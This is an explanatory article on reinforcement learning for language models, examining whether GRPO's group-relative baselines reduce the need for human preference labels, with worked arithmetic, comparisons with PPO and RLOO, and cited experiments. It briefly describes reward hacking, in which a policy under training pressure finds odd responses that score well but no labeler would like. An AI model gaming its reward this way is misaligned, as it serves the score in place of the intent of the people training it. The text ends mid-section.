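# Whether group-relative baselines reduce the need for human preference labels when language models are trained by reinforcement learning

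## What are human preference labels, and where do they enter training?

A human preference label is a person's judgment of which of two or more responses to the same prompt is best. AI companies collect these labels to train language models on tasks for which nobody can write a formula for a good answer. The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, each of the model's outputs receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. RLHF derives these rewards from human preference labels.

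Preference labels are expensive because people have to read the responses. Many developers now train models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to one prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Some descriptions of GRPO suggest that this comparison lets the model judge its own answers, so people no longer need to mark which are better. Whether this is right depends on what a preference label does during training and which component GRPO removes.

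### One prompt, from response to reward

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes how OpenAI trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before cycling to the beach on his first ever date. Suppose the model being trained, which reinforcement learning researchers call the *policy*, writes two summaries of this post. Summary A mentions that this is a first date and that he is nervous. Summary B mentions only a trip to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago. A person reads both and marks A as better. That mark is one preference label, and it records only which summary the person preferred, without a score, an explanation or a corrected summary.

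Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of this kind. Hired labelers chose the same summary as the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so even careful readers differ on about one pair in four. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the procedure from summaries to general requests and produced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time. Ranking four responses gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so labelers produce more comparisons for each response they read than they would by judging separate pairs.

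No person can score every response that a policy writes during reinforcement learning. The developers therefore train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the labels. It is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. The link between these numbers and the labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) credits to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two summaries, then

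$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a person prefers A. The person marked A, so the training loss (the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual choice) is fairly small, at 0.31, and training moves the two rewards further apart. Had the person marked B, the loss would be 1.31, and training would push the rewards towards the opposite order about 2.7 times as strongly. Over tens of thousands of labels, these small adjustments make the reward model a general predictor of what the labelers like.

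The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both would leave the predicted probability at 0.73. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the summaries written by Reddit users had an average reward of zero.

Once the reward model is trained, reinforcement learning can begin. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (in both OpenAI projects, Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO) changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. PPO also limits how far a single update can move the policy. Nobody labels anything at this stage. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for training on demonstrations that labelers had written, 33,000 for the reward model, and 31,000 for PPO, and they accurately describe the PPO prompts as "without any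 human labels". InstructGPT is still the standard example of a model trained on human preferences, because its reward model had already learned from preference labels. Even when a reinforcement learning run is said to use no preference labels, readers therefore need to know how the developers obtained the reward to tell whether training depended on such labels.

The labels improved the models. In the summarization study, people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on feedback to the Reddit users' summaries 61% of the time. A model ten times its size that had learned only by imitating the human summaries was preferred 43% of the time. Length explains part of the advantage, since the policies trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. After Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, people still preferred the largest policy's summaries about 65% of the time.

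A reward model learns the preferences of the particular people who labeled its training data. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on labels from four groups and tested them on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted the preferences of the unseen group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose labels they had trained on. The labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so the reward models had little room to improve. Ouyang and colleagues state that the procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of their labelers and researchers, and they do not claim that it aligns the model with "human values" in general.

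### The reward model and the critic

PPO for language models usually involves four models. The following table lists their roles, as given in *Efficient RLHF* (2023), a paper on reducing the memory that PPO needs.

| Model | What it does | Does it change during PPO? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses; this is the model that users will eventually talk to | Yes |
| Reference model | A frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, for measuring how far the policy has moved | No |
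| Reward model | Scores each response, as it learned to do from preference labels | No |
| Critic (or value model) | Predicts the reward that the policy will earn | Yes |

The reference model guards against a specific failure. A reward model is only an approximation of its labelers, and a policy under strong training pressure may find odd responses that score well and that no labeler would like (*reward hacking*). Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

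$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $\pi$ is the probability of that response under the current policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the reference model, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, if a response has become twenty times as probable as it was at the start of training, the penalty subtracts about 0.3 from its reward.

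The critic is the component most relevant to GRPO. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as an estimate of future reward, which the algorithm uses to calculate the *advantage*, or how much better a response did than expected. In the example of the two summaries, A and B have rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, leaving the penalty aside. If the critic predicts a reward of 1.0 for this prompt, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, and PPO makes A more likely and B less likely. If the critic predicts 0.8 instead, the advantages become +0.7 and −0.3. The sizes of the two steps change, but A's advantage is still one point higher than B's. If the reward model had scored the summaries the other way round, the policy would learn to write summaries like B. The critic could not correct this, because it is trained to predict the rewards that the policy actually receives.

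The human judgement is therefore in the reward model. People confuse it with the critic because both are large language models that output a number, and because developers often create the critic by copying the reward model, as both OpenAI teams did. Copying is convenient because a model that can already score responses will quickly learn to predict scores. After that, the critic is trained to predict whatever reward the system gives. If the reward were the number of times the letter "q" appeared in a response, the critic would learn to predict that number.

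GRPO replaces the critic with the group's average reward, but it still needs a source of rewards.

### Four things that people supply

Preference labels are one of several human contributions to training, and phrases such as "without human labels" tend to obscure the differences between them. Four of these contributions need to be counted separately.

*Preference labels* are the marks described above. Each label applies to a particular set of responses, and a reward model has to generalize from these labels to new responses. A person or another language model may assign the labels, as Wolfe notes in the online explainer *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*. Here, "human preference labels" means only those made by people.

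*Reference answers and tests* allow a program to compute the reward. The program checks whether a response matches the known solution to a mathematics problem or passes the test cases for a programming task. According to Wolfe's explainer, every prompt in the training dataset must have either a known answer or a rule for verifying one. Nobody has to compare two responses, but a person or another system must still produce the answer or tests for each problem.

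*Written criteria* describe a good response, typically in a rubric that a language model uses to judge responses. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used this approach to study sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Its 30,823 training prompts came from two collections of human preferences, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The policy generated eight new responses to each prompt, a judge scored them against a rubric, and GRPO used the scores as rewards. The GRPO training did not use the collections' preference labels. The human contribution to the reward was the rubric instead of a label on each pair, and the rubric's content matters a great deal.

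*Example responses* are texts that the model learns to imitate, usually before reinforcement learning starts. They include the demonstrations in InstructGPT and worked solutions to mathematics problems.

News coverage of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model made GRPO famous, shows how these inputs get confused. *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* (Science News, 2025) reports that R1 did not depend on "thousands of human-labeled data points" to learn how to solve hard problems. It also explains that the training program compared the model's answers with the correct ones and ran its code on test cases from competitions. The two statements are compatible if "human-labeled" refers to worked solutions. The reduction described was in example responses, but a reader could easily take it for a reduction in preference labels, which had never been the main way to teach mathematics,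 or conclude that the training needed no human material at all.

### Two forms of the claim

The claim that GRPO reduces the need for human preference labels has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, comparing a group of the model's own answers replaces human judgement, because the comparison shows which answers are better and the model learns from that. In the weak form, GRPO makes it practical to train on rewards from other sources, such as answer checks or AI judges, and those sources replace the labels.

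The strong form does appear in print. Tang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Programmability*, trained a model to answer questions about charts, and they introduce GRPO as an algorithm that "does not require an explicit reward or value model". The half about the value model (the critic) is correct. The half about the reward model is true of their own experiment, which used no learned reward model, but it is not a property of GRPO. Their next sentence states that they evaluate each group of responses with a reward function. This function has four parts: whether the final answer is correct, whether the model chose the solution strategy that an annotation marks as suitable for the chart, how closely the extracted data match a ground-truth table, and whether the output has the right format. Three of the four depend on material prepared in advance. (Not all of it was human work, since Tang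 and colleagues generated the questions and answers with Google's Gemini.)

In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), a story reprinted from Nature, Elizabeth Gibney wrote that "the model also scored its own attempts using estimates" where others would employ a separate algorithm. The separate algorithm is presumably the critic, and R1's own attempts supplied an estimate of the expected reward. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek reveals secrets of low-cost AI model* shortened this to R1 scoring its own outputs, omitting the important word "estimates". Gibney's story also reports that the rewards went to correct answers.

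Such sentences often confuse the critic, or value network, with the reward model. Paul Taylor, in *AI Wars*, an essay in the London Review of Books (2025), describes the value network as the model that "takes over the human role of assessing the language model's completions", and adds that DeepSeek does not need one. On that description, dropping the value network would mean dropping the stand-in for human judges, though Taylor then correctly explains that simple rules scored DeepSeek's answers. *DeepSeek* (2025), a review article by specialists, makes the same mistake when it says that GRPO abandons the value network and substitutes accuracy and format rewards for it. The group average replaced the value network, while the accuracy and format checks separately replaced a reward model trained on preferences.

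Researchers combine GRPO with reward models trained on human preferences, which would be unnecessary if the strong form were true. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a preference reward model, which it lists as one of three possible sources of reward under GRPO, alongside a program that verifies the response and a language model that applies a rubric. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, points out that GRPO depends on the reward model to rank the candidates in a group correctly, and that a wrong ranking pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

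The weak form is harder to assess because it is a claim about practice. Wolfe reports that developers usually pair PPO with preference-based rewards and GRPO with verifiable ones, but that they do so out of habit and either algorithm can work with either kind of reward. GRPO's popularity among developers who use answer checks is therefore weak evidence that GRPO made those checks possible. It also matters how much of a model's work has a checkable answer. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers sort the requests that customers sent to OpenAI's early models. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of them, and open-ended writing and brainstorming about 57%. Those figures predate ChatGPT, and the mix has surely changed since, notably because of programming, but a request for a short story still has no reference answer to check against.

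## Does a group baseline judge the quality of an answer?

A group baseline does not judge the quality of an answer, because it is an average of rewards that something else must first assign. GRPO's arithmetic shows this, and also shows why a fairly crude judge can be good enough to assign those rewards.

### GRPO step by step

DeepSeek introduced GRPO to train a model to solve mathematics problems. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) give two reasons in *DeepSeekMath* for dropping PPO's critic. The critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it uses a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because it must make a prediction at every token (a word or part of a word), while the reward model usually scores only the finished response.

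GRPO gets its baseline from extra samples instead. Take again the Reddit post about the first date, and suppose the policy writes four summaries of it. One round of training has five steps:

1. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt. Here $G$ is 4, while Shao and colleagues used 64.
2. A reward model scores each response. Suppose it gives the four summaries rewards of 2.1, 1.4, 0.3 and −0.2.
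3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward. The mean is 0.9, which leaves 1.2, 0.5, −0.6 and −1.1.
4. The algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. Here it is about 0.90, so the advantages are about 1.33, 0.55, −0.66 and −1.22.
5. The algorithm updates the policy to make the first two summaries more likely and the last two less likely.

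As a formula, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

(The figure of 0.90 comes from averaging the squared deviations over all four rewards, as the sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. Some programs divide by three instead, which would make every advantage here about 13% smaller.)

In the update, every token of a response gets that response's advantage. For token $t$ of response $i$, GRPO calculates

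$$L_{i,t}=\min\Big(\hat{A}_i\,\rho_{i,t},\ \hat{A}_i\,\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\Big)$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the response. The "clip" limits the size of the change, as in PPO. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, GRPO stops raising the probability of a token in a good response once the token has become 20% more likely. GRPO adds up these values for each response, divides the sum by the response's length in tokens, $|y_i|$, and averages the results over the group. It then changes the policy to increase this average minus $\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The PPO procedure described earlier subtracts this penalty from the reward, while GRPO keeps it separate.

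This calculation takes the rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$ as given. Shao and colleagues' pseudocode for GRPO lists reward models among the inputs and obtains each reward by running a reward model on the response. The caption of their diagram comparing PPO with GRPO names only the value model, or critic, as the part that GRPO removes. Their table of training methods lists "Model" as the reward function for both PPO and GRPO.

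The pseudocode for GRPO includes a step for retraining the reward model. Shao and colleagues train it further on the policy's newer outputs, mixed with 10% of the earlier data, because an old reward model may not be good enough to supervise a policy that has since changed. They trained the reward model on checks of whether answers were correct, not on human preferences, but GRPO would have run the same way with a reward model trained on preferences.

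*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, compares GRPO to grading on a curve. The comparison fits because a teacher has to mark the papers before a curve can turn the marks into grades, and GRPO likewise needs each answer to be scored before it can compare the scores within a group.

### Changing the rewards

The following table shows what happens to the advantages of the four summaries when the rewards change.

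| Change | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1, 1.4, 0.3, −0.2 | 1.33, 0.55, −0.66, −1.22 |
| Add 10 to each | 12.1, 11.4, 10.3, 9.8 | 1.33, 0.55, −0.66, −1.22 |
| Double each | 4.2, 2.8, 0.6, −0.4 | 1.33, 0.55, −0.66, −1.22 |
| Reverse the signs | −2.1, −1.4, −0.3, 0.2 | −1.33, −0.55, 0.66, 1.22 |
| Make all equal | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The advantages GRPO computes don't depend on the zero point or scale of the rewards. Adding 10 to each reward also adds 10 to the group's mean, so subtracting the mean cancels the change. Doubling the rewards doubles both their deviations from the mean and the standard deviation, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels that change too.

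Reversing the signs trains the policy to write summaries like the worst one, exactly as strongly as it was previously trained to write summaries like the best one. The four texts have not changed, but nothing in GRPO counteracts the reversal, because GRPO compares only the texts' rewards.

Shao and colleagues write that all the training methods they analyze, including GRPO, "fully TRUST" the reward signal, although nobody can guarantee that it is reliable. Their example is PRM800K, a dataset in which trained annotators marked the individual steps of mathematical solutions and got about 20% of the marks wrong. They leave algorithms that can cope with such errors to future work.

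A developer can derive rewards from a group of sampled answers, for instance by treating the most common answer as correct, but that vote is a separate step before GRPO averages the rewards.

### Why a baseline adds nothing on average

The example is a special case of a general result about baselines, which applies to a critic as well as to a group average. Reinforcement learning tries to change the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward. For a prompt $x$, this direction is the *policy gradient*:

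$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

The term $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ is the change in parameters that makes response $y$ more likely, and the reward determines how large a step to take in that direction. Now subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. If $b$ does not depend on which response the policy happened to write, its contribution to the average is $b$ times

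$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0$$

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so making some more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. The baseline multiplies a quantity that averages to zero, so its contribution also averages to zero.

For example, suppose the policy can write only two summaries, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Its only parameter is the log-odds of A, so a positive step makes A more likely. The gradient $\nabla\log\pi$ is +0.3 for A and −0.7 for B. The rewards are 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B.

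| Baseline | Step if the policy writes A | Step if it writes B | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.45 | −0.35 | +0.21 |
| 1 | +0.15 | +0.35 | +0.21 |
| 100 | −29.55 | +69.65 | +0.21 |

Without a baseline, B becomes more likely whenever the policy writes it, because its reward is positive. The policy improves only because A's steps outweigh B's over many samples. With a baseline of 1, either sample makes A more likely, and the standard deviation of the steps falls by three quarters. A baseline of 100 would make training too noisy to be practical, but the average step would still be +0.21. A good baseline lets the policy learn from fewer samples, but no baseline changes which summary has the higher reward.

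The proof assumes that the training system weights its samples correctly, but the software that generates responses often runs a slightly different or older version of the policy than the one in training. Developers correct for this with probability ratios like $\rho$ above, which they cap to prevent extreme values. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that capping breaks the cancellation, so a baseline can shift the average step. When the system applies the ratios token by token, subtracting the group mean generally introduces a bias unless the system makes a further correction. This bias comes from the capping and carries no information about which response is better.

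### Leaving a response out of its own average

The group mean also appears to violate the proof's main condition. It includes the reward of the very response that it is compared with, so it does depend on that response. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a simpler relative of GRPO, avoids the problem by averaging only the other responses:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

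*Back to Basics* (2024), which applied RLOO to learning from human feedback, compares this average to a parameter-free critic that the algorithm re-estimates at each step. Lambert explains that leaving out the response's own reward keeps the gradient estimate exactly unbiased, meaning that it equals the true policy gradient on average.

The two baselines turn out to be almost the same. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a short proof. Let $b_i$ be the mean reward of the other responses. The rewards of the whole group then add up to $r_i + (G-1)b_i$, so the group mean is $\big(r_i+(G-1)b_i\big)/G$. Subtracting this from $r_i$ gives

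$$r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G) = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i)$$

The best of the four summaries has an RLOO advantage of 1.6, since the other three have a mean reward of 0.5. Three quarters of 1.6 is 1.2, the result of subtracting the full group mean in step 3. The factor is the same for every response, so a developer can cancel it by slightly raising the learning rate (the overall size of each update). With 64 responses, the difference is under 2%. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) derives the same factor and treats it the same way.

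### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

The division in step 4 has larger effects, because the standard deviation differs from prompt to prompt and no single learning rate can cancel it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. Nearly all the answers to such questions get the same reward, so the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it makes the advantages large.

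Suppose the rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the policy answers each question eight times. Bay and Yearick show that the update for a question is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards if the algorithm divides by it, and to the standard deviation squared if it does not. In both cases the update also depends on how the correct answers differ from the wrong ones. A question with four correct answers has a standard deviation of 0.5, and a question with one correct answer has about 0.33. The question with one correct answer therefore gets about 44% of the weight of the evenly split one without the division, and about 66% with it.

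GRPO therefore no longer maximizes the average success rate exactly. According to Bay and Yearick, with large groups it maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the probability of answering a question correctly. A small improvement on a question that the policy solves 5% of the time counts more than twice as much as the same improvement on one that it solves half the time. Both averages are highest when the policy answers every question correctly, so the division changes how much weight each question gets in training but not what counts as a correct answer.

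Liu and colleagues' variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division. Han and Hu conclude that the variant is practically equivalent to RLOO. *DisCO* (2025) objects that Dr. GRPO still has a difficulty bias, because it weights questions by $p(1-p)$. In Bay and Yearick's one-parameter model, however, this weight is the gradient of the success rate $p$, so it is a bias only if the developer wanted to maximize something other than the success rate.

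Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the estimate statistically biased, because the standard deviation includes the response's own reward. This effect is not a constant factor. *REINFORCE++* (2025) proves that, for normally distributed rewards, GRPO's advantage differs on average from the true advantage for any finite group size. Part of the difference is the harmless factor $(G-1)/G$, and the rest comes from the division. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) shows that dividing RLOO's advantages by their own standard deviation gives exactly GRPO's advantages, because the constant factor cancels.

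It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) treats the division as the main difference between GRPO and RLOO apart from clipping, whereas Lambert emphasizes the clipping and how each method handles the penalty for diverging from the reference model. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found that RLOO worked much better than GRPO for agents that search the web. But removing GRPO's normalizations did not clearly help, and the paper attributes the improvement to RLOO's use of fresh samples from the current policy.

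GRPO's formula also divides by the length of each response, $|y_i|$. Liu and colleagues observe that this spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets, so the policy's wrong answers tend to get longer. The researchers found the same division in several popular implementations of PPO. GRPO can therefore favor some responses over others for unintended reasons unrelated to quality.

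### Groups with equal rewards

When every response in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero. (Programs usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The policy then learns nothing from the group, whether the answers were all excellent or all terrible.

Groups often contain only correct or only wrong answers, and these provide no training signal. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers will be all correct or all wrong with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. For a group of eight, this is under 1% when $p$ is 0.5 but about 66% when $p$ is 0.05. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, using the rate at which the language model Llama-3.1-8B had solved each problem in 64 attempts. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would provide no training signal. With groups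 of 64, the figure drops to 17%. It cannot fall below about 11% because the model solved some problems in all 64 attempts and others in none.

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) had to plan around such groups when they trained a model to write formal mathematical proofs. A program called Lean checked each proof and gave it a reward of 1 or 0. From about 140,000 theorem statements, the researchers selected around 10,000 that earlier work had proved, because unsolvable problems give no useful signal. They also set aside responses with zero advantage and updated the policy only when they had collected enough of the others. When all 32 proofs in a group fail, GRPO with only Lean's reward gives each one zero advantage, so the group baseline can't be used to identify the most promising proof.

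When the reward has several parts, GRPO can also give a trivial difference between answers the same weight as an important one. *EFRame* (2025) describes groups in which all the answers are correct or all are wrong, so that a minor part of the reward, such as a bonus for brevity, decides the advantages. Suppose four answers are all wrong and the two shorter ones get a bonus of 0.02. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.01, so the advantages are +1 for the short answers and −1 for the long ones. A group with two correct and two wrong answers, and no bonus, has the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the rewards.

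### Why relative scores are enough

The same indifference to zero point and scale makes the judge's task easier. GRPO needs to know how the responses to one prompt compare with each other, and it does not need a score that means the same thing across prompts. This suits reward models trained on human preference labels particularly well, because the Bradley–Terry model also uses only differences between rewards. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, note that preference labels do not determine a unique reward function unless the reward of some reference response is already known. One could add 10 to the rewards of every summary of one Reddit post, leave the other posts alone, and explain the labels equally well. Subtracting the group mean removes any such offset. (A critic can remove it too, but it first has to learn the offset for each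 prompt.)

Shao and colleagues write that the group-relative calculation "aligns well with the comparative nature of rewards models". This is correct, but it refers to a reward model that has already learned from comparisons of responses made by people or some other judge. GRPO compares the resulting rewards to produce the advantages. It does not replace the earlier comparisons that produced the labels, although the remark is easy to misread that way.

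Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) make a similar remark in *Multi-hop Reasoning via Early Knowledge Alignment* when they introduce GRPO for systems that answer questions by searching documents. The remark does not apply to those systems. They are trained with rewards for accurate answers, so there are no ranked pairs for the group comparison to align with.

GRPO can also work with a judge that only ranks responses, without measuring how much better one is than another. If such a judge ranks the four summaries correctly, giving them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points produces advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These are close to the original 1.33, 0.55, −0.66 and −1.22, so the policy still learns to favor the first two summaries.

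Ranking loses information. Two nearly identical summaries end up as far apart as two very different ones, and a judge that has to rank four equally bad summaries without ties will create false differences between them. Experiments are needed to measure how much this harms training, and Bay and Yearick mention rank-based advantages only as a subject for later analysis. The order also has to be right, since a judge that ranked the summaries backwards would train the policy to write bad ones.

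GRPO requires a new judgment of every response the policy writes during training. Shao and colleagues trained on about 144,000 questions with 64 responses each, so one pass through the questions produces more than nine million responses. That is too many for people to judge, so a program or another model has to do it.

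## With the same reward, does a group baseline need fewer human labels?

A group baseline probably doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed, although nobody appears to have measured this directly. A good baseline lets the policy learn from fewer responses. If people scored every response during reinforcement learning, fewer responses would mean fewer labels. But people usually finish labeling before reinforcement learning starts, so a policy that needs half as many responses saves computing time without reducing the number of labels.

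A group baseline could still save labels indirectly. If it produced a better policy from the same reward model, a developer could train the reward model on fewer labels and still match the quality reached with the old baseline. The first thing to establish is whether the policy does improve, and several experiments test this by comparing baselines under a shared reward.

### RLOO and PPO on the same preference labels

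In *Back to Basics*, researchers at the AI company Cohere compared RLOO with PPO in early 2024. They used a version of the Reddit summary dataset with 93,000 labeled pairs and Anthropic's HH dialogues with 112,000. They trained Pythia, with 6.9 billion parameters, on both datasets and Llama, with 7 billion, on the dialogues only. For each combination of dataset and model, they used one reward model for all the reinforcement learning methods, so RLOO and PPO depended on the same labels.

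GPT-4, instead of human judges, compared the policies' summaries with reference summaries and their dialogue responses with the responses people had preferred in the dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won.

| Method | Baseline | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogues (Pythia) | Dialogues (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Critic | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
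| REINFORCE | Running average of past rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | Mean of the other response's reward | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | Mean of the other responses' rewards | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

With four responses per prompt, RLOO beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 percentage points in three comparisons. Only part of this lead can come from the group baseline. On the Llama dialogues, switching from PPO to the vanilla policy gradient, which keeps the critic but drops clipping and some of PPO's other components, gained 20.3 of the 32.1 points. Replacing the critic with a running average and treating the whole response as a single action added 3.0. Switching to RLOO added the remaining 8.8, but it also raised the number of responses per prompt from one to four, so this step does not isolate the baseline's effect.

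PPO may also have been a weak comparison. Its Llama dialogue responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO. Asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO policy answered in one sentence that stretching can cause soreness or injury. The RLOO policy also named strain and inflammation as causes and advised stretching gradually. A judge looking for the more helpful response could easily prefer RLOO's. In addition, three learning rates were tried for RLOO and only two for PPO, and GPT-4's verdicts were not checked against people's.

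*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a similar result for a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline raised the reward much more than PPO did. The paper hypothesizes that PPO's critic introduced bias and instability.

These results make it plausible that RLOO could match PPO with fewer labels. They don't show how many fewer, because every policy in *Back to Basics* learned from a reward model trained on the full dataset.

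### How PPO's λ setting affects the comparison

PPO's performance depends heavily on a setting called λ (lambda), which controls how much PPO relies on its critic. The critic predicts the final reward again after every token. Let $\delta_t$ be the change in its prediction when the policy writes token $t$. For the last token, $\delta$ is the actual reward minus the critic's last prediction. Leaving aside the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the advantage of token $t$ is

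$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose a summary earns a reward of 1.5, and the critic predicted 1.0 before the first token and 1.1 after it. If λ is 1, all the intermediate predictions cancel, and the first token's advantage is 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5. If λ is 0, the advantage is 1.1 − 1.0 = 0.1, and the actual reward isn't used directly. Lower values of λ make the advantages less noisy but more affected by the critic's mistakes.

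With λ at 0.95, the weights shrink quickly over a long response. A change 100 tokens later has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. The final reward therefore affects the training of a long solution's early tokens almost entirely through the critic's predictions. In *Back to Basics*, PPO earned the most reward with λ at 1, and steadily less at 0.95, 0.5 and 0.

DeepSeek found the same sensitivity in mathematics. The supplement to its 2025 Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, compares PPO with GRPO on the MATH problem set. The policy was DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which has 16 billion parameters and uses 2.4 billion of them for each token. At λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source versions of PPO, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO, but at λ = 1 it nearly matched GRPO. DeepSeek still preferred GRPO because PPO needs this extra tuning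 as well as memory for the critic. It adds that a critic has particular trouble with long reasoning, since the policy may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start.

The description of this experiment does not specify the reward. However, MATH problems have known answers, so a program can check the responses under either algorithm, and PPO needs no more preference labels for this than GRPO does. DeepSeek's training software also separates the reward from the algorithm, computing rewards in different modules from the one that runs PPO or GRPO. The supplement credits reinforcement learning in general with reducing the annotation burden, compared with training on example responses.

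Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, came closer to isolating the effect of the critic. They trained reward models on a mixture of human preferences and answers marked correct or incorrect, then used the same reward models for PPO and GRPO. Their PPO also normalized each reward using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, as GRPO does, but kept its critic.

The two algorithms' average scores differed by at most 0.3 points across five tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge, while the starting model scored up to about three points lower. Replacing a reward model of 9 billion parameters with one of 32 billion raised the averages by 0.6 to 1.6 points, so the choice of reward model mattered more than whether the algorithm used a critic. The comparison was imperfect because Hou and colleagues had to shrink GRPO's negative rewards to keep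 training stable, and none of the five tests measured human preferences.

### When the reward model is unreliable

GRPO may even need a better reward model. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models via Group Preference Reward Shaping*, argue that it relies heavily on reward models trained on human preferences, which give noisy scores. The labels record which response people preferred, but GRPO also uses the size of the gap between the reward model's scores.

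Their method, Group Preference Reward Shaping (GPRS), still compares responses within a group but ignores how far apart their rewards are. It scores each response by the share of the group, including itself, that the reward model rates no higher than that response. For the earlier summaries with rewards of 2.1, 1.4, 0.3 and −0.2, the scores are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. GPRS then subtracts the mean score, leaving advantages of 0.375, 0.125, −0.125 and −0.375.

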